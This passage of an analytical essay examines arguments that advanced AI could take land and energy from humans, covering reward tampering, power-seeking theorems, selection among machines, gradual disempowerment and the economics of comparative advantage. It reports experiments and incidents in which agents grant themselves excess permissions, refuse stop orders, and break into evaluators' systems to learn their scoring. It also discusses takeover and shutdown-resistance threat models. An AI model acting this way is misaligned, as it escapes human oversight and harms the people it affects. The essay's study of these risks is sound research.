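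A clever agent can find out which is correct by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. When it does, it receives the number on the paper as its reward. It then has no reason to improve the world, because it can get full reward by making the camera see a 1 for ever.

Taping a printed 1 over the camera lens would secure the agent's reward only until somebody noticed and switched the agent off. To keep its reward, the agent would have to stop people from interfering and then guard against everything else that might damage the camera, such as asteroids and cosmic rays.

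A simple calculation shows why the agent might never stop improving its defences. Suppose it can receive a reward of 1 every second for N seconds, and p is the probability that something destroys the arrangement at the start. Its expected total reward is

N(1 − p)

In Cohen's example, an agent reduces the risk over a million years (about 3.2 × 10¹³ seconds) from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷. By this formula, it would gain about 28 million units of expected reward. The formula does not include the energy spent, so unless designers penalize the agent for using energy, it gains from any reduction in p, however much energy that takes.

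People need some of that energy to grow food. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for the energy and leave none. Although the agent's reward can never exceed 1, there is no limit to the energy it would use, because it can always try to make that reward more certain. Bostrom's hypothetical AI likewise keeps recounting its million paperclips to be more certain of the total.

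The superintelligence might not use all the available energy, because each new layer of defence might go wrong. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen accepts that an agent almost certain of its reward would become wary of untried actions, such as taking apart its own computer, so it might eventually stop building. But people would have to survive until then, and the agent would have an incentive to act early to remove their power to interfere.

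Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the argument in the interview:

1. The agent can form hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person can.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands when information is worth having.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
4. It can test the explanations cheaply.
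5. An agent with enough possible actions could probably find some way to take over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a weaker one in any contest it is possible to win.

The argument fails if any of these assumptions is false, and some agents clearly violate them. The third fails for a chess program, because "I am rewarded for winning" is a far simpler explanation than one involving a computer on Earth. The fourth fails for an agent that maximizes only its next five rewards, because an experiment would use up too much of that time. Cohen has also designed a cautious agent that violates the second.

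Cohen and colleagues discuss other possible remedies and their concerns about each. Developers could train an agent to imitate people, have it infer what people want from how they behave, or have it pick at random from a set of fairly good actions instead of always choosing the best. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) had already described design principles that remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward. The conclusion therefore applies to a type of agent that developers could choose not to build.

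Another objection, from the AI researcher Alex Turner, is that training favours programs that earn reward, but those programs need not have reward as their goal. Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to discover its goal as it goes. An agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what counts as success, and it could tamper with that evidence. Cohen's reply seems right for agents that keep learning from feedback while they work. It applies less directly to language models, which receive reward mostly during training and then follow written instructions.

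### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Cohen and colleagues study one kind of goal, while premise 2 is about most goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the simplest mathematical support for it. Let Π₁ be the set of plans an agent can carry out now, and let Π₂ contain all of those and some new ones. If V(π) is the expected value of plan π, then

sup V(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π) over Π₁

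where "sup" means the highest value the agent can reach or approach. In other words, free extra options never make the best attainable result worse. Real resources are not free, though. Acquiring them takes time and may provoke resistance, so an agent can be worse off for having tried.

Turner and four colleagues went further in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), asking how often the extra options would be better. Suppose an agent must either switch itself off or enter a hall with three rooms, in any of which it can stay for ever. The four possible endings have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some order. Of the 24 possible orders, 18 give the highest value to a room, so a patient agent would enter the hall in 18 cases and switch itself off in six. If the hall had 99 rooms, it would enter in 99% of cases.

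The general theorem concerns an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards. E is the average over the goals the agent might have. γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures patience, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve a range of possible goals.

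"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that if the futures open from one state include a copy of those open from another, the first state has at least as much power for most ways of rearranging the rewards. Under some further conditions, actions that keep more options open also tend to be the best ones. An agent that has been switched off usually has only one future, so most arrangements of rewards favour avoiding shutdown.

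Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents will take resources from people, but the theorem does not prove this. Their definition of power is also neutral about goals. As Thorstad points out, an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek power in this sense too.

Thorstad also shows that counting states can give strange results. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour going there. So either developers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or we can learn little about what a sensible agent would choose from the number of states. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second view.

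His more important objection is that training does not produce values at random. He values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disapproves of robbing her. Being able to swap those values on paper doesn't mean he could easily have grown up with the reverse. In the hall example, 18 out of 24 is a probability only if training is equally likely to produce each order. The theorem therefore supports premise 2 but cannot show how often developers would produce a dangerous goal.

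### Whether real goals would be so demanding

Even an agent that would benefit from more resources may not try to get them. Thorstad could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone arguing that everyone dies has to show that an AI would want resources strongly enough, and care about people little enough, to take everything.

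He doubts that developers would produce such an AI. When he told the language model GPT-4o to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence against the old fear that an AI would interpret instructions too literally, but it is weak evidence about what a powerful AI would do. A system can know what people value without pursuing it, and one that meant to deceive them would give the same answer.

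Some philosophers think that real intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, so a superintelligence would abandon foolish or cruel goals. Bales and colleagues reply that many intelligent people in history threatened large parts of humanity and never abandoned such goals.

Grace accepts that strict maximisers would come into conflict over resources. If one person wanted everything to be red and another wanted everything to be a cube, red cubes would satisfy both, unless there was too little energy to finish both projects. But she doubts that most AIs would be strict maximisers. Engineers could build a system that kept a house tidy by following a huge number of rules of the form "if this happens, do that", without ever searching for new ways to tidy. Customers might prefer such a system, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's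 success by unexpected means.

She is also not sure that inconsistent systems would correct themselves as Omohundro expected. An agent might prefer apples to bananas, rank bananas equal to oranges, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it tried to remove the conflict by ranking oranges equal to pears, its preferences would still be circular.

The main reply, which Bales and colleagues take from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is that the ability to pursue goals is useful. Developers may build this ability in deliberately, or it may emerge when they train a system to do complicated work. Events since 2022 partly support this reply. Grace described a possible economy in which customers mostly wanted systems that turned one thing into another, such as a description into a picture, but companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks. However, an agent that spends a day repairing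 a program is still very different from one that would rearrange the world to keep that program repaired.

Goals can also be limited in time. Grace observes that someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game should not spend that time acquiring resources to play better chess. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous only because it cares about all its future games. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to build AIs that do.

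Short deadlines help less if a system can act very quickly. An AI told to maximise this year's profit could still gain from seizing a rival's computers early in the year. And if even one system with a long-term goal could defeat all the others, it would not matter that most had modest goals. People might use other AIs to guard against such a system, but Cohen expects an advanced agent to offer the guards full reward forever if they don't intervene. Guards that also cared about people would have a reason to refuse.

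Giving an AI a goal it could fully achieve with few resources may not be enough to limit its resource use. As in the examples of the recounted paperclips and the guarded camera, it might use more resources to become more certain of reaching the goal. Designers would also have to limit how certain it tried to be, or penalize it for using energy and land. Even then, it might treat people who could switch it off as a threat.

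J. Dmitri Gallow tested instrumental convergence in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by asking what rational agents would tend to choose if their desires were picked at random. He found that they tend to leave less to chance, preserve their existing desires and keep more choices open for later, but he found no general tendency to acquire resources. Thorstad, following Gallow, adds that removing people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

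Bales and colleagues reply that developers will not pick an AI's desires at random, so Gallow's results may not apply to the systems they build. Turner's theorem may not apply either, because it also relies on counting possible goals. Many AIs may have goals for which resources are unusually useful if companies train them to earn money or win contests, but fewer will if companies train them mainly to be helpful within limits.

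An AI's training might not work as intended. Bales and colleagues describe a program that was rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, so it steered in circles to collect them and never finished the race. Another learned to collect shields while monsters were attacking it, and kept collecting them when there were no monsters left. Thorstad points out that many examples of learned goals going wrong in new situations involve very simple systems. Grace adds that AI might learn human values about as well as it learns faces from photographs, and it hardly ever draws a face without a nose. But people can spot a missing nose more easily than they can tell that an AI cares too little about farmland, especially before the AI has the power to take any.

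### What current AI agents take without permission

Experiments can test whether existing agents acquire access or resources that their tasks do not require. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, had seven AI models administer a simulated Linux computer. The models could complete each task with limited permissions, but extra access offered an advantage. In one task, an agent had to create an account that could only read certain files. If the agent also gave itself full control of the machine, that would count as seeking power.

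An automated judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human checkers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4% of the total. After that correction, rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often made up instructions for later tasks and started on them. The models acquired unneeded resources less often than they made unneeded changes to the system. Warning the models that they would be terminated if they failed too many tests did not increase the overall rate.

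The rate rose on longer tasks, from 1.0% when a model took five turns or fewer to 8.7% when it took 16 to 20. Some models also refused to stop when told to. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of security alerts ordering it to abandon its work, even though they contained the correct code. Its responses described the alerts as what looked like attempts to trick it. That worry is reasonable for a system administrator, but it would also make a mistaken agent harder to stop.

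These figures may be too low, because Azarm and colleagues told the judge to ignore unnecessary use of administrator powers where it was standard practice. The tasks were also short, and companies have since released more capable models.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked at how training affects such behaviour. They gave 76 written scenarios, on subjects such as hacking and avoiding shutdown, to successive versions of the small language model OLMo-3-7B-Think. In the earliest version tested, which had learned only from example answers, 25% of its answers showed reasoning of the kind instrumental convergence predicts. The share rose to 38% after the developers trained the model on preferences between answers. The developers then used reinforcement learning on problems with answers a computer could check, such as mathematics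 and coding. The share reached 46% early in this stage but fell to 12% by the end.

More reinforcement learning did not always produce more power-seeking, at least in this model's written answers. The exact percentages are uncertain because a second automated judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers, and on 55% at the peak. The model was also only answering questions, with nothing at stake.

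Agents outside such experiments have gone further. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported on agents that had broken into another company's computers during a test, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluators would score them.

Low rates of resource seizure in experiments are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. An agent that would seize resources only if it expected to succeed would take nothing in a test where people could easily stop it. But this also makes the argument hard to test, because its supporters can say that any well-behaved agent is still too weak to succeed.

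## The argument from selection among machines and institutions

Machines could take over people's resources even if none of them tried to. Suppose some automated factories stay off farmland while others build on it. If the second group grows faster, it will eventually make up nearly all the factories, whatever goals their designers gave them. This requires only that machines compete, that their differences last from one generation to the next, and that nobody stops the faster-growing ones.

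### People as parts of the technosphere

In *Technosphere*, the geologist Peter Haff (2023) uses the term for the network that people form with everything they have built. It includes most of the world's people, machines, farm animals and soils, as well as banks, armies and governments. It grew with little overall planning, and Haff thinks it is now largely beyond human control. He says its "intrinsic purpose" is survival, meaning that its parts act in ways that keep it running, not that it is conscious.

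Haff had already set out six rules for this system in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (2014). One is that a person cannot control a technological system that can behave in more ways than the person can. Two others describe an exchange in which most people must do some work that keeps the technosphere going (the rule of performance) and the technosphere must give most people conditions in which they can live and work (the rule of provision). A lorry driver, for instance, delivers fertiliser to farmers and spends the wages on food grown with that fertiliser.

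The exchange protects people only while the technosphere depends on their work. The Tyee's *We Built Technosphere Now We Must Resist* (2024) quotes Haff's remark that, from the technosphere's point of view, people too ill or disabled to work are "broken parts" and "in effect discarded". Most rich countries care for these people, but they rely on people with jobs to fund and provide that care. Haff considers human work essential, so he expects the technosphere to fall apart if change becomes too fast for people to keep up. If machines could do all of that work, the technosphere could survive such change, and Haff's description of people who cannot work would apply to everyone.

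Haff expects energy use to keep rising, arguing that a system with plenty of energy has more ways to increase its use than to hold it level. But the number of ways something can happen does not show how likely it is, and the same objection applies to counting an agent's options to show that it will seek power. David Turner (2020), in *Growth of the Technosphere*, gives more concrete causes. Companies that don't invest in better machinery lose customers to those that do, and countries that neglect military technology risk conquest.

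Switching to solar power would not remove these pressures or the competition for land. *In a Climate-neutral Solar Economy, Would the Technosphere Outcompete the Biosphere?* (2019), a reply to Kleidon, suggests that an expanding solar-powered technosphere might take in more living things as crops and livestock, but this would do little for wild species.

Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017), in *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*, object that Haff leaves too little room for human choice. People reflect on what technology is doing and change course, as when governments banned CFCs to protect the ozone layer and Germany decided to give up nuclear power. These examples show that people can reject a particular technology, but not that they can limit technology as a whole, because manufacturers switched to other chemicals and Germany to other sources of energy. Donges and colleagues also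 note, in Haff's favour, that World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, has matched the world's actual use of resources well since the early 1970s, even though it includes no planner steering the economy.

### How substrate-needs convergence works

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen apply selection to the parts of machines. They call their argument substrate-needs convergence, the substrate being the material that something is made of. It concerns machinery that can learn and no longer depends on people, and it runs as follows:

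1. Hardware wears out.
2. Self-sufficient machinery must make its own replacement parts, so it must run the mines, chemical plants, chip factories and power stations this requires.
3. Its parts and programs vary. Those whose side effects help to produce more of the same parts become more common, whether or not anything planned those effects.
4. Hardware tolerates, and its production needs, conditions that kill living bodies.
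5. The machinery's safeguards cannot detect and correct all of these side effects. Those they miss build up until people can no longer live on Earth.

The programs running a group of chip factories might differ slightly in how thoroughly they clean toxic waste gas. A program that cleans it a little less thoroughly saves energy, so its factory makes more chips, and more copies of the program end up running on them. If inspectors catch the large leaks, the programs that remain are those whose leaks are too small to notice.

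The fourth step depends on chemistry. A human body stays alive through constant chemical reactions, which need water and a temperature near 37 °C. A chip is useful because its material hardly reacts under ordinary conditions, but this also means that making one takes extreme conditions, such as melting silicon at over 1,400 °C.

Landry and Ellen think this would happen even to a superintelligence that began with good intentions. Their argument therefore differs from instrumental convergence, in which an agent takes resources because they serve its goal. Ellen compares the process to infection with *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite reproduces inside the cat. The rat is far more capable than the parasite, but its abilities don't protect it. Ellen adds that safeguards for human benefit would slow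 the machinery's own reproduction, so variants that had lost them would spread.

Landry estimates that selection of this kind would take less than 500 years to cause ecosystem-wide extinction. Ellen gives four reasons for expecting it to work much faster than biological evolution. Machines would start with working functions that they could put to new uses. They could copy code exactly and with little effort, and they could build new hardware in days or months, while people take decades to grow up. The Earth's present state is also far from the conditions that would suit machines.

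The first three are good reasons to expect machines to evolve faster than animals. The fourth could count for or against this, since a wide gap leaves machines more to gain from changing the planet but also takes longer to close. None of the four gives a rate, so the figure of 500 years is Landry's judgement, not a calculation. Growth in energy use of 2% a year could do as much damage in about 315 years, even without selection among machines.

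### Whether selection could be prevented

Selection needs variation, and critics point out that engineers can copy information with almost no errors. Suppose a machine stores three copies of each bit (a 0 or a 1) and goes by the majority. If each copy has an independent chance p of being wrong, the majority is wrong with probability

3p² − 2p³

When p is one in a million, this is about three in a trillion. With five copies it falls to about one in 10¹⁷. Human reproduction is much less exact, since a child is born with roughly 70 new mutations.

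Landry and Ellen reply that most of the variation would come from sources other than copying errors. Machinery that learns is always changing its own code, newly made parts differ microscopically, and an old function can have new effects when its surroundings change. This partly answers the objection, because even a perfect copy of a program can do something new and harmful in a different factory.

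But the machinery could protect just one program from change, and that program could watch all the others and shut down any that began to spread at people's expense, much as an immune system attacks cancer. A critic who proposed this accepted that such a program would not evolve by itself, so people would have to build it. It would also have to work better than a human immune system. A cancer that kills one person hardly ever spreads to anyone else, but a single system running the whole planet would have no healthy neighbours to replace it if it failed.

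Another critic suggested that a civilisation of AIs could hold a norm against damaging the biosphere, just as most Hindus in India will not eat beef although cattle would make good food. Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, and that cattle and people need nearly the same environment and benefit from each other, which would not be true of machines and people. Ellen also argued that practically every machine would have to show restraint, because any that did not could keep growing.

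The point about different needs is fair, but the demand for near-perfect restraint is too strong because it leaves out enforcement. Property can survive even if most people are capable of theft, as long as they catch enough of the thieves. A norm among machines could hold in the same way if the majority could find the machines that break it early and had the power to stop them.

How early depends on the speed of selection, which critics also question. Suppose one machine in a million is unrestrained, and that unrestrained machines multiply by 30% a year. If restrained machines multiply by b a year, the unrestrained ones become half of the total after

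t = ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.30/(1 + b))

years.

| Yearly growth of restrained machines | Years until half are unrestrained |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1,789 |
| 25% | 352 |
| 15% | 113 |
| 0% | 53 |

Selection hardly matters in the first three rows, because even the restrained machines grow fast enough to overheat the planet within decades. It matters most in the last row, where the majority has stopped growing. If that majority used as much energy as the world does today, the minority would need 53 years to match it and about 24 more to warm the Earth by six kelvins. Selection can therefore undo a limit on growth that nobody enforces, but there would be decades in which to enforce one.

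The argument then depends on the fifth step. Landry and Ellen argue that safeguards can act only on what their sensors measure and their models predict, whereas selection acts on every physical effect that helps a part multiply. In their view, there will always be more of these effects than any safeguard can track, however intelligent the machinery is.

That is plausible, but it doesn't mean the effects that escape will add up to something lethal. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable without tracking individual molecules. Machinery could likewise measure temperature, oxygen in the air and crop health, and close factories when any of them worsened, even without identifying which part was responsible. Ellen accepts that machines can control temperature and pressure, but expects harm from countless subtler conditions. Some harm of that kind does go unnoticed for a long time. Companies began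 selling CFCs around 1930 and scientists first reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, though governments still had time to act.

Landry and Ellen give good reasons for the first two steps, and the third follows if the parts vary in ways that last. They support the fourth only partly, because hardware can tolerate heat or poisons without needing them outside the factory. They only assert the last and most important claim, that the uncorrected effects must end in human extinction. Ellen asks critics to show that machinery could model these effects well enough to correct them. But Landry and Ellen claim that extinction is certain, so they should be the ones to show that no safeguard could work. Their argument does identify a danger that would remain after developers had solved alignment.

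### Selection by customers

Companies already choose which AI systems to copy and which to abandon. Hendrycks (2023) bases his argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* on this selection, so he does not need to assume machinery that makes its own parts. He imagines one company that tells its AI agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options plus some profitable illegal ones, so it tends to do better, and competitors copy it. Companies also remove human checks that slow their agents down, after which people have less and less say over what later agents are like. Millions of generations of AI could pass in one human lifetime.

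Hendrycks expects the most successful agents to be "selfish", meaning that they spread at the expense of others. Some developers may build agents that care about people, but he thinks less scrupulous agents will outcompete them. The example of the two companies holds only if an agent that risks breaking the law earns its owner more than it costs, which may not be true where the police and courts are effective. Hendrycks seems to accept this, since he proposes regulation and a coalition of cooperative AIs to restrain selfish ones.

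In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that selection among AI systems is much more like breeding dogs than like evolution in the wild. Breeders wanted friendly, obedient animals and got them. Customers want helpful, obedient AI systems, so competition between developers should produce more of them. In a talk, *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry argued that this holds even in a fierce commercial race.

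Domestication is a good reason to doubt that AI systems will turn on their owners, but little reason to think everyone else is safe. Cattle are docile, yet people gave them land that bison and antelope had used, because they wanted beef and milk. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that livestock outweigh wild mammals about fourteen times. Similarly, an obedient AI could efficiently buy up farmland for a power company that asked it to.

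Biologists have since taken up the dispute. In April 2026 *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the systems compete in an open environment. An AI could pass on what it had learned, which animals cannot do through their genes. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that an AI could also look for useful code in unrelated systems and add it to its own, much as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and his co-authors want humans to keep "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI systems.

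Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that today's systems are fully domesticated. A moth's deceptive markings evolved because they helped its ancestors survive, whereas a language model gains nothing for itself by deceiving a user. This contrast is less clear than it sounds, because developers keep and build on the models that users like. A model that flatters people may well leave more successors than one that tells them the truth. Developers can still notice this and choose differently, which is Boudry's main point.

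He agrees with Müller and colleagues that nobody should release self-replicating agents into the wild. He is somewhat reassured that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. But a parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, so the comparison would hold only while AI systems still needed people to build and power their computers. It would not apply to the self-sufficient machinery that worries Landry and Ellen.

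### Institutions that no longer need people

Companies and governments could stop providing for people even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people reasonably well mainly because the institutions depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and customers mostly get their money by working. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

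AI could remove each of these dependencies. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to faster competitors, and a country that did so might fall behind its rivals. People might stay rich for a time through investments or government payments while their share of spending shrank. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers would stop making things that only people need. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that preventing this would mostly require managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's basic needs are met.

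Landowners have cleared people off the land for this kind of reason before. From the late eighteenth century, many landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted their tenants to make room for sheep, which brought in more money. The landlords didn't need to hate their tenants to do this, and the sheep displaced people without intending to. Many of the evicted tenants found work in factories or emigrated. If machines could do every job, people who lost their land would have nowhere comparable to go.

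Kulveit and colleagues think the obvious remedy, in which governments tax the machines' output and share it out, would create a new danger. The state has far more power over people who live on its payments than they have over it. Their evidence comes from "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income and need little tax from their citizens. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and tend to be less accountable to everyone else.

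The record of oil states is mixed. Kuwait gives its citizens free healthcare and subsidised housing. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it invests much of the income for the public. Equatorial Guinea has earned billions while most of its people stayed poor. Good institutions can evidently survive when a government doesn't depend on taxpayers, at least if the institutions were there first. But all of these governments still needed human soldiers and officials, and there is no example yet of a government that needs neither.

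Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's control over institutions. Making each AI system follow its instructions would not be enough, because the instructions might come from a company or a ministry that no longer had any reason to care about the public.

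Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks Kulveit and colleagues leave out most of what people would do in response. Their account describes many ways in which a loss of influence leads to further losses, but hardly any in which it provokes resistance. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think is coming, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. Strikes, new political movements or conflict between countries could therefore change the course of AI long before it could replace everyone.

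This is a sound objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and governments to use AI to detect unrest before it spreads. Jedlička shows that opposition is likely, but not that it would succeed. Its chances probably depend on timing, because strikes hurt employers only while they need the workers, and soldiers can refuse orders only while armies still use them.

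## Whether trade and ownership would keep people fed

Suppose governments keep enforcing contracts, nobody seizes anything, and machines can do every job better than people. Whether people can eat then depends on what they can sell and what food costs. Optimists expect people to keep finding paid work and those who own land or machines to live well without it.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

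Comparative advantage depends on what each side gives up to do a job. Suppose a machine can write 100 programs or clean 10 rooms in an hour, while a person can write two programs or clean one room. To clean a room, the machine's owner gives up 10 programs, while the person gives up only two. Both gain if they trade one clean room for five programs, even though the machine is better at both jobs. The person gets five programs for an hour's work instead of two, and the owner gives up five programs for a clean room instead of 10.

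The same example also puts a ceiling on the wage. A person cleans as much in an hour as the machine does in six minutes, so anyone who can rent a machine will pay the person no more than six minutes' rent:

w ≤ (h/m) × r

Here w is the hourly wage, r is the hourly rent of a machine, and h and m are the amounts of work the person and the machine do in an hour. The ratio h/m is for the job the person does best relative to the machine, and in this case it is 1/10.

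Both sides gain from trade whether r is high or low, but the person's ability to buy food depends heavily on r. Suppose a day's food takes six minutes of machine work and $2 worth of land and energy.

| | Machine time is scarce | Machine time is cheap | Machine time is cheap, land and energy are dear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent of a machine for an hour | $200 | $2 | $2 |
| Highest hourly wage | $20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
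| Land and energy in a day's food | $2 | $2 | $6 |
| Price of a day's food | $22 | $2.20 | $6.20 |
| Hours of work to buy it | 1.1 | 11 | 31 |

Cheap machines lower wages more than they lower the price of food, because food production also needs land and energy, whose cost the machines don't reduce. In the last column, other buyers have bid that cost up, and the person would have to work more than 24 hours to earn a day's food.

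The writer Charles Dillon makes this objection in general terms, arguing that comparative advantage shows who should do which job to produce the most, but not what anyone will earn. About a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet today, though they have a comparative advantage in something. Korinek likewise told the American Enterprise Institute in Pethokoukis's *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI* (2022) that two parties may both gain from an exchange even if its terms are too poor for one of them to live on.

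People can also live on something other than wages. A person can buy enough food if

wH + R + B ≥ pF

where H is the hours worked, R is income from property, B is help from the state or other people, p is the price of food and F is the amount the person needs. Comparative advantage bears only on w.

### Noah Smith's case for scarce computing

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better than people at everything. He compares AI to a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because time spent typing is time lost from making deals. AI needs computing power, which is limited at any given moment. Smith thinks machine time could therefore stay expensive enough to keep wages high, since people can work without it.

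In Smith's example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 in the same appointment. The AI's owner should still leave the patient to the human, because using the AI as a doctor would give up $2,000 to gain $1,000.

Some readers replied that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answered that more AI would make society richer, and richer people would want more from AI, so its time would always have valuable uses. This is possible, but the wage depends on the value of the next hour of machine time, not the most valuable hour. Owners will give the first machines the most profitable engineering work. Once that work runs out, another hour of engineering may be worth less than $1,000, in which case a machine will treat the patient. Smith's argument therefore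 requires demand for AI to keep up with the supply of computing, and no law of economics ensures that it will.

Econlib offers a physical reason to expect scarcity. Transistor gates are now spaced about 48 nanometres apart, and a carbon atom is about 0.34 nanometres wide, so it puts the remaining improvement in density at roughly 140-fold. That figure is too low, because a chip has two dimensions, and shrinking both by a factor of 140 would fit nearly 20,000 times as many transistors on it. People could also build more chips even if transistors stopped shrinking.

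Smith noted an important exception to his own argument. Only AI needs computing power, but people need energy too. If owners could get more computing by using more energy, he wrote, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings". He cited two smaller precedents. Farm businesses take most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and historians think that growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century.

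He has since made this exception central to his argument. When he reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026, he added that the economic danger of AI was less that it would take people's jobs than their land and energy. He repeated the point in *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, where he favoured reserving some natural resources for people or sharing out the income from AI. The best-known defender of comparative advantage therefore agrees that it does not protect people from buyers who want their farmland.

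### Turning energy into chips

Steve Newman, a software developer who writes about AI, raised the exception with Smith by email in March 2024. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, he asked why an owner who wanted only to maximise output would spend anything on feeding workers. The owner could instead turn farmland into a solar farm, reprogram farm robots to clear building sites, and use the materials from housing to make more robots. Newman accepted that computing power is limited today, but argued that over several years energy and materials can be turned into more of it.

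In defence, Smith cited Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Energy prices have not risen that fast, so Smith argued that something other than energy must be holding chip production back. Newman replied that companies could keep building the previous kind of factory even if the newest kind became too expensive, and Smith agreed.

By the end, Smith and Newman disagreed about little. If nature or the law limits the resources that go into AI, people should have plenty of work. If there is no limit, people can still live on a share of the wealth. With neither a limit nor a share, many people would become destitute, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI could replace every human skill. Newman does not expect any serious natural limit to last.

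Judging by land prices, both men seem partly right. The world has nearly 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Covered with solar panels, that area would supply about 65 kW at Kleidon's yield. A data centre using that much power would cost $2.3 to $3.9 million at the prices van Berkel gives, while the same area of average American cropland costs about $2,800. As Smith says, computing equipment is currently a much tighter constraint than land. But if the price of the land rose tenfold, the cost of the project would rise by only about 1%, whereas a farmer could not afford such an increase in land prices. The shortage of chips protects farmland by limiting how many data centre developers are buying land, and that protection will end if chip factories catch up with demand.

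Newman raised other objections in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*. People may do worse work as well as slower work, and explaining a job to a person may take longer than having an AI do it. The best jobs for people may also change faster than people can retrain. The first two objections weaken even the guarantee of a positive wage. If a human cleaner breaks more than the cleaning is worth, nobody will hire that cleaner at any positive wage. Newman also pointed out that Smith moved from economics to politics when he said governments would not let people starve.

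### Capital, invention and ownership

Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, accepts that comparative advantage alone cannot ensure a living wage, but he thinks other forces probably will. Over the past three centuries, population growth, cities and better transport have brought each worker into competition with millions of others, some better at every job. Wages rose anyway, because capital and technology grew faster than the supply of labour. He also points out that workers have received 50 to 60% of output for at least 200 years, although machines now do almost everything people did in 1800.

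This is good evidence against the idea that automation must make workers poorer. It is weaker evidence about machines that can do every job. A company can start another copy of an AI in minutes, so the supply of labour could grow faster than capital in a way it never has before. People's wages could also fall while labour's share of output stayed constant. Barnett's formula fixes that share but counts machines as labour, and a growing part of the share goes to them.

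Invention may also raise wages without making land affordable, as in Barnett's formula. Even if Tabarrok is right about average wages, food could still become more expensive for the poor, unless the new technology also made it possible to grow far more food on each hectare.

Tabarrok's other answer is that people own the machines, so the profits will go to people, who will spend some of the money on things that other people make or do. They might value a human teacher or waiter even when a machine could do the job. He says his case would be weaker if fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence replaced many workers without adding much to invention or total income, or if people spent most of their new income on virtual goods that only AI can make.

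Ownership is the stronger of his answers, because owners receive income whether or not they are useful. But the *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorest half of the world's adults had only 2% of the world's wealth, while the richest tenth had 76%. However much total wealth grew, a 2% share would buy only about 2% of the land if everyone else wanted land just as much. Ownership would therefore keep people fed only if they owned far more than most do now, or if the owners of machines had little use for farmland.

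### The horses that engines replaced

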